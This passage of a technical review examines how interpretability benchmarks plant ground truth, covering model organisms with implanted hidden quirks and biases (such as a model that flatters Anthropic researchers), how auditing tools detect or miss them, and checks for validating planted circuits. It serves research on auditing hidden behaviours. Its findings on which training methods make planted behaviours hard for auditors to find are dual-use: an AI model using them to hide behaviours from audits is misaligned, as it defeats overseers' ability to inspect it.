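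### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Designers usually fine-tune a finished model on a small dataset about a single topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this leaves traces in the model's activations even when it reads text unrelated to that topic. They ran the fine-tuned model and the original on such text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. Amplifying this difference while the fine-tuned model wrote often made it produce text resembling its fine-tuning data.

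*How to train your model organism* scored this by converting the difference into words and measuring the share related to the planted behaviour. For the two baking organisms trained on documents, the share was 22.5% and 25.2%, including words like "Ingredient" and "recipe". For the other 17 organisms in the same collection, it was at most 5.5%.

An investigator who finds such a trace has learned something true about the fine-tuned model. But the trace is there because the training data was concentrated on the planted behaviour, and a model that had picked up the same behaviour from scattered examples in ordinary training might not have one.

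Some of the best results in AuditBench may depend on similar traces. The tool that has the model continue raw text succeeded in up to 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents, which are raw text, but its advantage was much smaller on models trained on transcripts. Another tool has the model write the user's next message. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour of the model that flatters Anthropic researchers in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, while chat alone rarely revealed it. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic because such users had filled its training data. The investigator then checked this clue by comparing how the model treated different users, so the final answer was sound. But the tool might not have produced the clue for a model that had developed the same favouritism without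 such a dataset.

### One quirk, seven training methods

*The Model Organism Lottery* tests how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. Szablewski and colleagues made 61 organisms from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each has one of three quirks: the false baking facts, a preference for Italian food or the fixation on submarines. The six training methods were transcripts, documents and DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data.

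The seventh method, meant to be more realistic, repeats OLMo 2's original DPO stage with some of the data altered to contain the quirk, which is possible because the model's training data are public. The researchers then trained 96 further models to learn the quirk from the replies of a teacher, which was one of the existing organisms. Each student came from the other model family, to prevent its teacher from passing on traits through hidden signals in the text.

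Model organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the version with the altered DPO stage. The researchers left the document-trained models with the submarine quirk out of the main results because an investigator could often guess that quirk from ordinary replies.

The table shows how often an investigator identified the quirk with the help of an activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's activations.

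| How the model acquired its quirk | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, altered DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Replies of a teacher trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Replies of a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Replies of a teacher trained by DPO | 5.6% |

A benchmark that used only one row of this table could make the same tool look moderately useful or nearly useless, depending on the row. The other tools' results also varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed between quirks and sometimes between the two base models. When Szablewski and colleagues wrote new synthetic training data for the submarine quirk, the resulting models were harder to read than the originals, though they showed the quirk just as often.

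Chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain this, because shuffling the order of the training data hardly changed the results. But the researchers had the resources to run that test only on the baking quirk, which the tools rarely found in any version, so the results had less room to vary.

Mixing in unrelated data also had less effect than expected. Minder and colleagues had found that it reliably weakened the traces, even at one part to ten. Szablewski and colleagues mixed it in at a ratio of one to one and ran eight comparisons using activation oracles. The quirk was clearly harder to detect in two and clearly easier in two, and the mixing made little difference in the other four.

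One proposed explanation is that student models are hard to interpret because they learn from a teacher's ordinary replies and so don't inherit the odd style of the original training data. That fits the results, but the students might also have learned a slightly different quirk. A student could show the quirk as often as its teacher does, but on different prompts.

### What fine-tuning damages

Fine-tuning can also harm a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. Daniel Tan and colleagues raised this in a June 2026 post, *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*. According to *How to train your model organism*, they noted that many published model organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the original models.

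The October paper measured the damage in 80 Pando models with rules about buying cars. It then trained 80 replacements by DPO on the same rules, each of which follows its rule at least 95% of the time. In one test, a language model judge tries to tell the organism's reasoning on maths problems from the original model's. If the two are indistinguishable, the judge is right half the time. The table gives averages over rules with one to four levels.

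| | Original Gemma 2 2B | Published organisms | Retrained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.6% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| Chat quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.5 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Judge's accuracy in spotting the organism's reasoning | 50% | 77% | 55% |

The published organisms lost little general knowledge, but they were noticeably worse at chat and reasoned in a recognisably different way. Both kinds of organism give the planted answers, so Pando's accuracy filter would not distinguish between them.

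Some of this was deliberate. Zhong and colleagues trained these models to answer only "yes" or "no" because they wanted model organisms that would not explain themselves. If someone asks for a reason, the model often stops after "because". This is useful for testing tools that must work without explanations, but it puts simply talking to the model at a disadvantage in a study that compares the two approaches.

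Adding ordinary data does not reliably fix these problems. In a smaller test of published Pando models trained with some general web text, chat quality was 37% to 38% below the original, and the judge recognised their reasoning at least 96% of the time. The medical organisms trained with added chat data also reasoned less naturally, partly because they had picked up formatting from that data, such as bullet points.

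The paper recommends DPO and then moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

The organism is unchanged at q = 1 and loses the planted behaviour entirely at q = 0. In one model with the age bias, the behaviour was as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning recovered as q fell, but the behaviour became too rare to meet the requirement at q = 0.6 and below.

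All these measures treat similarity to the original model as the ideal. That is reasonable for chat quality, because tools should be tested on a working model, but it is less justified for how the behaviour is stored. A model that acquired a bias during ordinary training need not be close to any particular version without the bias. Mixing the original weights into an organism also almost guarantees a good score. The paper warns that designers could optimise for its measures without making organisms more realistic.

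### Does narrow training make a behaviour easier or harder to read?

The two 2026 papers seem to disagree. In the *Lottery* results, the version with the altered DPO stage and the students of DPO teachers were usually among the hardest to read, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning makes the tools look better than they are. *How to train your model organism* found that organisms closer to the original model were easier to read with one tool, the logit lens. This tool converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict if they came at the end of the network.

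The evidence from Pando is weaker than it first appears. Nearly every tool did better on the published organisms with better general ability, but so did the investigator that saw only ten answers and had no access to the model, which couldn't have benefited from the model's chat quality. Pando attributes this pattern to the rules, since a simple rule is easier to guess and training a model to follow it does less damage.

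Comparing each organism with its own replacement removes the problem, because both follow the same rule. In this comparison, changes in the four quality measures accounted for 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved, beyond the effect of the number of levels. Organisms that regained more general knowledge and chat quality tended to become easier to read. The result held when the researchers left out any one organism. Of the other eight methods they compared, only circuit tracing showed a significant relationship, and that relationship depended on individual models.

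One example is a three-level rule that usually rejects BMWs and accepts Toyotas. In cases where the brand led to a "no", the logit lens showed "BMW" more prominently in the retrained model than in the published one. With the published model, four of five attempts to work out the rule produced one about price alone, which was right 56% of the time. With the retrained model, four of five attempts produced rules that were right 74% to 77% of the time.

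The paper also reanalysed 19 of the *Lottery* organisms and found that logit-lens success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with chat quality. Most of this correlation reflects the training method, since organisms trained by DPO did better on all three measures than those trained on transcripts or documents. With so few models, the reanalysis does not show that general knowledge or chat quality itself made the organisms easier to read with the logit lens.

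The submarine models bring the disagreement to a point. Under the logit lens, the version with the altered DPO stage was the easiest of five to read, with submarine-related words receiving about five times as much probability as in the models trained on transcripts. Yet activation oracles and steering had found this version among the hardest. (The logit-lens totals are tiny, less than a thousandth of the probability in every case, and the judge counted "rail" and "defenders" as related to submarines.)

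Much of the conflict arises because the tools read different things. The main *Lottery* results use the difference between the organism and the original model, which contains traces of the narrow fine-tuning. The correlations with general ability appear when the logit lens reads the organism alone. When the lens was applied to the difference, its success had no clear relation to general ability (the correlation with general knowledge was 0.16). Narrow training could therefore help a tool that compares two models while damaging the activations that another tool reads directly. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the damage and the traces separately.

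The medical organisms suggest that even the logit-lens result isn't general. A related tool, the Jacobian lens, surfaced more words about the race bias in models with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). It surfaced fewer words about the other biases in models with better chat quality (correlations of −0.40 for gender and −0.49 for age).

Someone who audits a real model often has no earlier version to compare it with, so scores from tools that rely on this comparison may be less relevant. Model organisms alone also cannot show which of these training methods is closest to ordinary training. That would require models with behaviours nobody planted, for which the designer does not know the answer in advance.

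## How can planted ground truth be checked before a benchmark uses it?

A designer can catch many mistaken references with tests that take far less compute than training the models. The table lists eight checks in the order a designer might run them, along with the failures each can reveal.

| Check | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Behaviour on held-out inputs | The model never learned the planted mechanism |
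| 2. Removal of the planted feature | The model never learned it, or uses a substitute |
| 3. Changes to everything except the planted feature | The model uses something else as well, or instead |
| 4. Interventions inside and outside the labelled circuit | The circuit is incomplete, or the work happens elsewhere |
| 5. More than one kind of ablation | The circuit is incomplete, or several circuits fit |
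| 6. Several training seeds | Several mechanisms fit the data equally well |
| 7. Trivial baselines | A simple cue could replace the planted one |
| 8. Search for substitutes | The model responds to more than the reference names |

None of the eight reveals an unrealistic mechanism. To look for one, the designer has to compare the model with a normally trained one, as Gupta and colleagues did with the weights of their transformers.

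### Eight checks on one invented model

Suppose a designer trains a small transformer with 16 attention heads to sort customer messages into "urgent" and "routine". She labels the messages by coin flip, so that their original text can't predict the label (the idea behind label reassignment), and then inserts the word "invoice" into every urgent one. She also trains the network to use head A to detect the word and head B to pass the result to the output. She decides in advance that her claims must hold in at least 95% of cases.

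She begins with 1,000 new messages, half of them containing "invoice". The model gets 490 of the 500 with the word right, and 495 of the 500 without it. She needs both figures, because a model that called every message urgent would be right on all 500 messages with the word.

Next she takes the 490 messages that the model correctly called urgent and replaces "invoice" with "ladder", which is equally common in both classes. The model now calls 475 (97%) of them routine. Real models can fail this check badly. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document and then replaced the questions with empty text. The model kept 64% of its answers. It may have had other evidence for some of them, but a benchmark that marked the question as important would have had weak support for that label on most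 of the model's predictions.

For the third check, the designer keeps "invoice" and replaces the surrounding text with sentences from product reviews and news reports. The model calls 478 of 500 such texts urgent. If it had also needed an angry tone, for example, it would have called many of them routine. Unfamiliar text matters for circuits too. Gupta and colleagues note that their strictness loss keeps components outside the circuit constant only on inputs from the task, so those components may still affect the output on other inputs.

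The model fails the fourth check. The designer takes 100 pairs of messages, one with "invoice" and one without, and runs the model on the message with "invoice" while copying in one head's activation from the other message. If the circuit is right, copying in either labelled head's activation should change the answer to "routine". Head B's activation does this in 97 pairs, but head A's does it in only 61. No single head outside the circuit changes more than 2 answers.

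Something else must be detecting the word when A does not, so the designer swaps A together with each of the 14 outside heads in turn. Swapping A and a head called C together changes 97 answers. The word reaches the output through A alone in 61 of these pairs and through C alone in 2, and either head is enough in the remaining 34. Testing the outside heads one at a time missed C because A usually still carried the word to the output when C was swapped.

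Testing every pair of the 14 outside heads would take 91 more experiments, but 14 heads form 16,384 sets, so no designer can rule out every combination in a larger network. Swapping a random half of the outside heads at once, as Anders and Garriga-Alonso did in training, takes fewer experiments and can still reveal groups that work together. Here the designer adds C to the reference and repeats the check on 100 new pairs, because she chose C after seeing the results on the first 100.

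For the fifth check, she replaces all 13 heads that are still outside the circuit. Of 100 answers, 96 stay the same when the replacement values come from one other message, 95 when they are averages, and only 71 when they are zeros. The outside heads probably contribute a constant that the output needs. Her reference therefore lists the heads that carry information about the word, not everything required to run the model, and she should state this limit when she publishes it.

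Published circuits are rarely tested in comparable ways. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. The choice of procedure can greatly change a circuit's score. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six discovery algorithms on GPT-2 small for the task of naming who receives something. One algorithm's circuit scored a perfect 1.000 in a patching test but 0.217 when everything outside it was set to zero. Another circuit scored 0.894 and 1.000 on the same two tests, although none of its top heads appeared in the circuit researchers had found by hand.

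The designer then trains the model ten times from different random starting weights. All ten versions pass the first three checks, but six have a backup head like C, though not always the same one. So "the model looks for 'invoice'" is true of her training recipe, while the list of heads applies only to one network. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends publishing seeds, model checkpoints, ablation settings and thresholds so that an auditor can recompute such results.

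Trivial baselines can reveal simple cues that the designer created by accident. Inserting a word made the urgent messages slightly longer, so she trains a classifier on length alone. It is right 53% of the time, far too little to explain the model's accuracy. Trivial baselines can also show whether the reference is too easy to guess. A baseline that ignores the network and names the rarest word in each message picks "invoice" in 80% of urgent messages, so she should add equally rare words to both classes before she scores any real method.

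Another useful check, recommended by *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is to compare the effect of ablating a claimed circuit with that of ablating random sets of components of the same size. The 16 heads form 560 sets of three, and 105 of those contain B. Swapping any of the 105 would change nearly every answer, so a large effect from swapping A, B and C together is little evidence that A and C belong in the circuit. The review also recommends testing whether an intervention affects other behaviours, but this model has none because it performs only one task.

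Finally, the designer searches for substitutes by inserting each of 5,000 common words into 20 routine messages. The model labels 18 of the 20 messages urgent when "invoices" is inserted and 7 when "billing" is inserted, while no other word changes more than 2 labels. She adds "invoices" to the reference and notes the weaker effect of "billing". Without this step, her benchmark would have penalised a method for reporting that the model responds to "invoices". The search covers only single words, so it could miss a phrase that has the same effect.

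### How many models to audit

A benchmark may contain dozens or hundreds of models, and a designer may have time to run all eight checks on only some of them. If a share p of the references are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen models all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

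If 30 models are checked and none fails, the upper bound on the error rate is still about 10%. At that error rate, a method that always names the planted feature can outscore a faithful one. If one of the 30 fails, the bound rises to about 15%. Lowering it to 1% takes 300 models with no failures.

The bound is slightly lower when the audit covers a large part of a fixed collection. If an audit checks 30 of the 86 models in a collection the size of InterpBench and all 30 pass, up to 6 references in the collection (7%) could still be faulty. If 7 were faulty, the audit would have less than a 5% chance of missing them all.

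The calculation assumes that the checks catch every fault. If they catch only 80% of faulty references, the bound for 30 clean models becomes 3/(0.8 × 30), or 12.5%. The calculation also assumes a random sample. Checking 30 models from the easiest tasks would reveal little about the rest, and checking ten seeds of the invoice model would mostly test that one recipe.

### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

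The invoice model gave 15 wrong answers on its 1,000 held-out messages. The planted rule, "urgent if the message contains 'invoice'", predicts none of them, so something else must have influenced those answers.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a test in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They ran a circuit on inputs that the full model gets wrong and counted how often it gave the same wrong answer. In their main case, indirect object identification (naming who receives something), GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes.

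The table shows their results for the circuit found by hand and for circuits from three automated methods. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep.

| Circuit | Correct answers reproduced, mean ablation | Mistakes reproduced, mean ablation | Correct answers reproduced, resample ablation | Mistakes reproduced, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
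| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Only two names are possible, so a coin flip would reproduce half the model's mistakes. Most of the circuits reproduced far fewer because they usually gave the right name where the model had given the wrong one. The three automated methods were all set up to match the model's full output, including its mistakes, so the shortfall does not come simply from training the circuits to give the right name.

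The model's mistakes may just be close calls that any small disturbance could reverse. To test this, Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers that the model chose by equally small margins. Matching the margins narrowed several gaps on multiple-choice science questions, but a gap remained for every circuit on the name task.

They also found some of the missing parts. The model made 225 mistakes on 26,000 new sentences, and the circuit found by hand reproduced 14.2% of them. After they added 63 entries, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure raised the share of mistakes reproduced to between 17% and 41%, and biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name raised it to 20%.

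The added heads reproduced 137 mistakes. In 107 of these, the right name returned when the researchers changed the object information those heads carried, for instance from "bone" to "snack". The model's choice of person therefore depended partly on the object being given, and the original circuit leaves out this dependence. A benchmark using that circuit as its reference would mark heads that carry this information as false positives.

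The test only works if the model makes enough mistakes. If the designer's circuit reproduced 5 of the invoice model's 15 mistakes, the true rate could lie anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Zhang, Geng and colleagues left out two tasks because the models made only five and seven errors. The main InterpBench models matched their planted circuits on all the validation data, so they provide almost no mistakes to test. Even a high rate would not prove that the model uses the designer's circuit, because two different mechanisms can make the same mistakes. The researchers call error reproduction necessary but not sufficient.

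### Testing a model against stated rules

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose writing down rules that any correct mechanism must obey and testing each example against them. They trained two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into database queries, but showed only one copy the schema, a description of the database, during training. The requests used synonyms of the real column names, so the model was supposed to look up the correct name in the schema. The copy trained without the schema still got 93.5% of table and column names right on new requests, apparently by learning which names usually went with which words.

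An example passes only if it satisfies all three rules:

1. Changing the relevant word in the schema changes the model's preference between two answers by at least a set amount.
2. Restoring the original activation at that word, in a single layer, recovers at least 90% of the change.
3. The layer that most often works across all examples also works in this one.

The copy trained with schemas passed on 76 of 100 examples, and the copy trained without them passed on 59. Habibi and colleagues take the gap as evidence that their rules distinguish the intended algorithm from pattern-matching. The ranking is correct, and it held when they varied the thresholds. But the copy trained without schemas still passed more than half the time, so a designer who checked only one model could easily approve the wrong mechanism.

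The second rule may be too lenient. The two versions of a prompt differ in only one word, and restoring the activation at that word in the first layer is nearly the same as typing the original word back in, so almost any model that passes the first rule should pass the second. A stricter rule could require the same effect from restoring a later component that is supposed to carry the column name to the answer.

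Habibi and colleagues write that choosing thresholds properly will require control tasks with known mechanisms. A designer would therefore need planted ground truth to calibrate the rules before using them to check planted ground truth. Compiled transformers could provide the ground truth for calibration because their mechanism doesn't depend on training. The approach also requires a task with one intended algorithm, a condition most planted benchmarks meet.

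### When the check and the method use the same test

The designer of the invoice model found head C by swapping activations. A discovery method that uses the same swaps in the same combinations will also find C, but a method based on another principle may not. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) calls a form of this problem "validation circularity", where researchers validate a circuit with the same ablation experiments they used to discover it.

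Ju and colleagues made this argument earlier about attribution methods. A faithfulness test that removes one word at a time is itself an attribution method, called leave-one-out, so it measures only how closely another method resembles leave-one-out. They demonstrated this with three methods on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Marg averages over plausible replacements for a word, and HEDGE scores groups of words after covering the others with blank padding. Higher scores are better.

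| Method | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved this for linear models, so the effect doesn't depend on anything complicated inside the model. For example, if the model is x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is (6, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3. A test that uses zeros therefore favours methods that rank x₁ first, such as gradient × input. If the test instead adds the same amount of noise to each input, x₂ has three times the effect of x₁, so the test favours methods that use only the size of the gradient.

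Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier. They found that when the test removed pixels, the ranking changed with the value used to replace those pixels. The ranking was more stable when the test added pixels to an empty image, but most of the score then came from images unlike anything in the training data.

This kind of agreement seems fine as long as the benchmark claims only to test how well methods find what the reference lists. If a reference lists the heads whose activations change the answer when swapped, a method that measures exactly this deserves to win. The result becomes misleading when a reader takes the winner to be the best method for understanding models in general.

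A designer can also validate the reference with a different kind of evidence. Label reassignment can show without any ablation that a model uses a feature, because the model could not be so accurate without using it. For circuits, the designer can require the reference to pass under every intervention that the competing methods use, and drop models where the results conflict. The designer would then drop the invoice model if any competing method used zero ablation. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes the models on which the methods disagree most.

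Formal verification replaces sampled tests with proofs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network and its circuit into one network that feeds both the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a small region. On four image datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of circuits found with sampled inputs had this property. Circuits found with the verifier always had it and were only slightly larger. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, searching with the verifier took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with a quarter of a second using sampled inputs. Verification doesn't yet scale to the largest models.

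In that experiment the researchers still set everything outside the circuit to zero, so the proof depended on that choice of ablation. A second version of the proof covers a range of replacement values. Neither version proves that a circuit is the only one, and Hadad and colleagues describe a small network with several circuits that are exactly right on every input.

A designer could check a planted mechanism in a very small network without ablation, by using the weights to prove how accurate the network must be if it works as described. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer finds the largest number in a list, then used that explanation to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They tested the proofs on networks from 151 random seeds. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds,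 so a tight bound is evidence for the explanation. Gross and colleagues expect larger networks to be harder, because many small errors with no pattern add up over the course of a proof.

### Planting nothing

A benchmark can avoid mistaken planting by using behaviours that language models already have. *Would this change your answer?* does this, and scores an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model will respond to a changed prompt.

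The CHIVE pipeline samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. A language model acting as the investigator picks out an unexpected behaviour and tries different edits to the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B read a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 responses it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

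Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers label a claim true if they measured a change of at least 50 points and false if they measured at most 15, and they discard results in between. The gap is useful because 30 responses give a noisy estimate. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, the standard error of a measured change is about 13 points.

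The investigator also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but the benchmark uses only the measured outcomes as ground truth, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

In the main experiment, a predictor model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each of 1,294 claims about Gemma was true. It had either no tool or up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation. The table gives the AUC for three predictors.

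| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result also held for a second target model and for different numbers of tool calls. Yet the same kinds of tool had helped investigators find planted quirks in fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that a planted quirk is easy to spot because it shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. In these natural cases, the cause was usually visible in the prompt, and the predictor needed to know whether it led to the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder stated such a link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

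This method also has labelling problems. Of 1,637 claims about Gemma that had a clear cause, 204 failed when another agent tried to reproduce the edit from its description, and another 139 involved edits that changed more than one thing. The researchers removed both groups, but the tools didn't help on either the filtered or the unfiltered claims. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

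The test let predictors read activations but not change them, because an intervention inside the model could come close to running the experiment itself. This rule excludes steering, activation patching and other methods that work by intervening. The behaviours also all have causes that a prompt edit can isolate. Someone with access to the model could make that edit, so the benchmark is only a proxy for questions that no such edit can answer.

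Zhong and colleagues also score predictions, but they know which fields matter because they planted the decision rules. Without planting, a benchmark can measure only whether a prediction is right. The rule "urgent if the message contains 'invoice'" predicts the invoice model's answers equally well whether head A or head C detects the word, so prediction scores can't replace a reference circuit.
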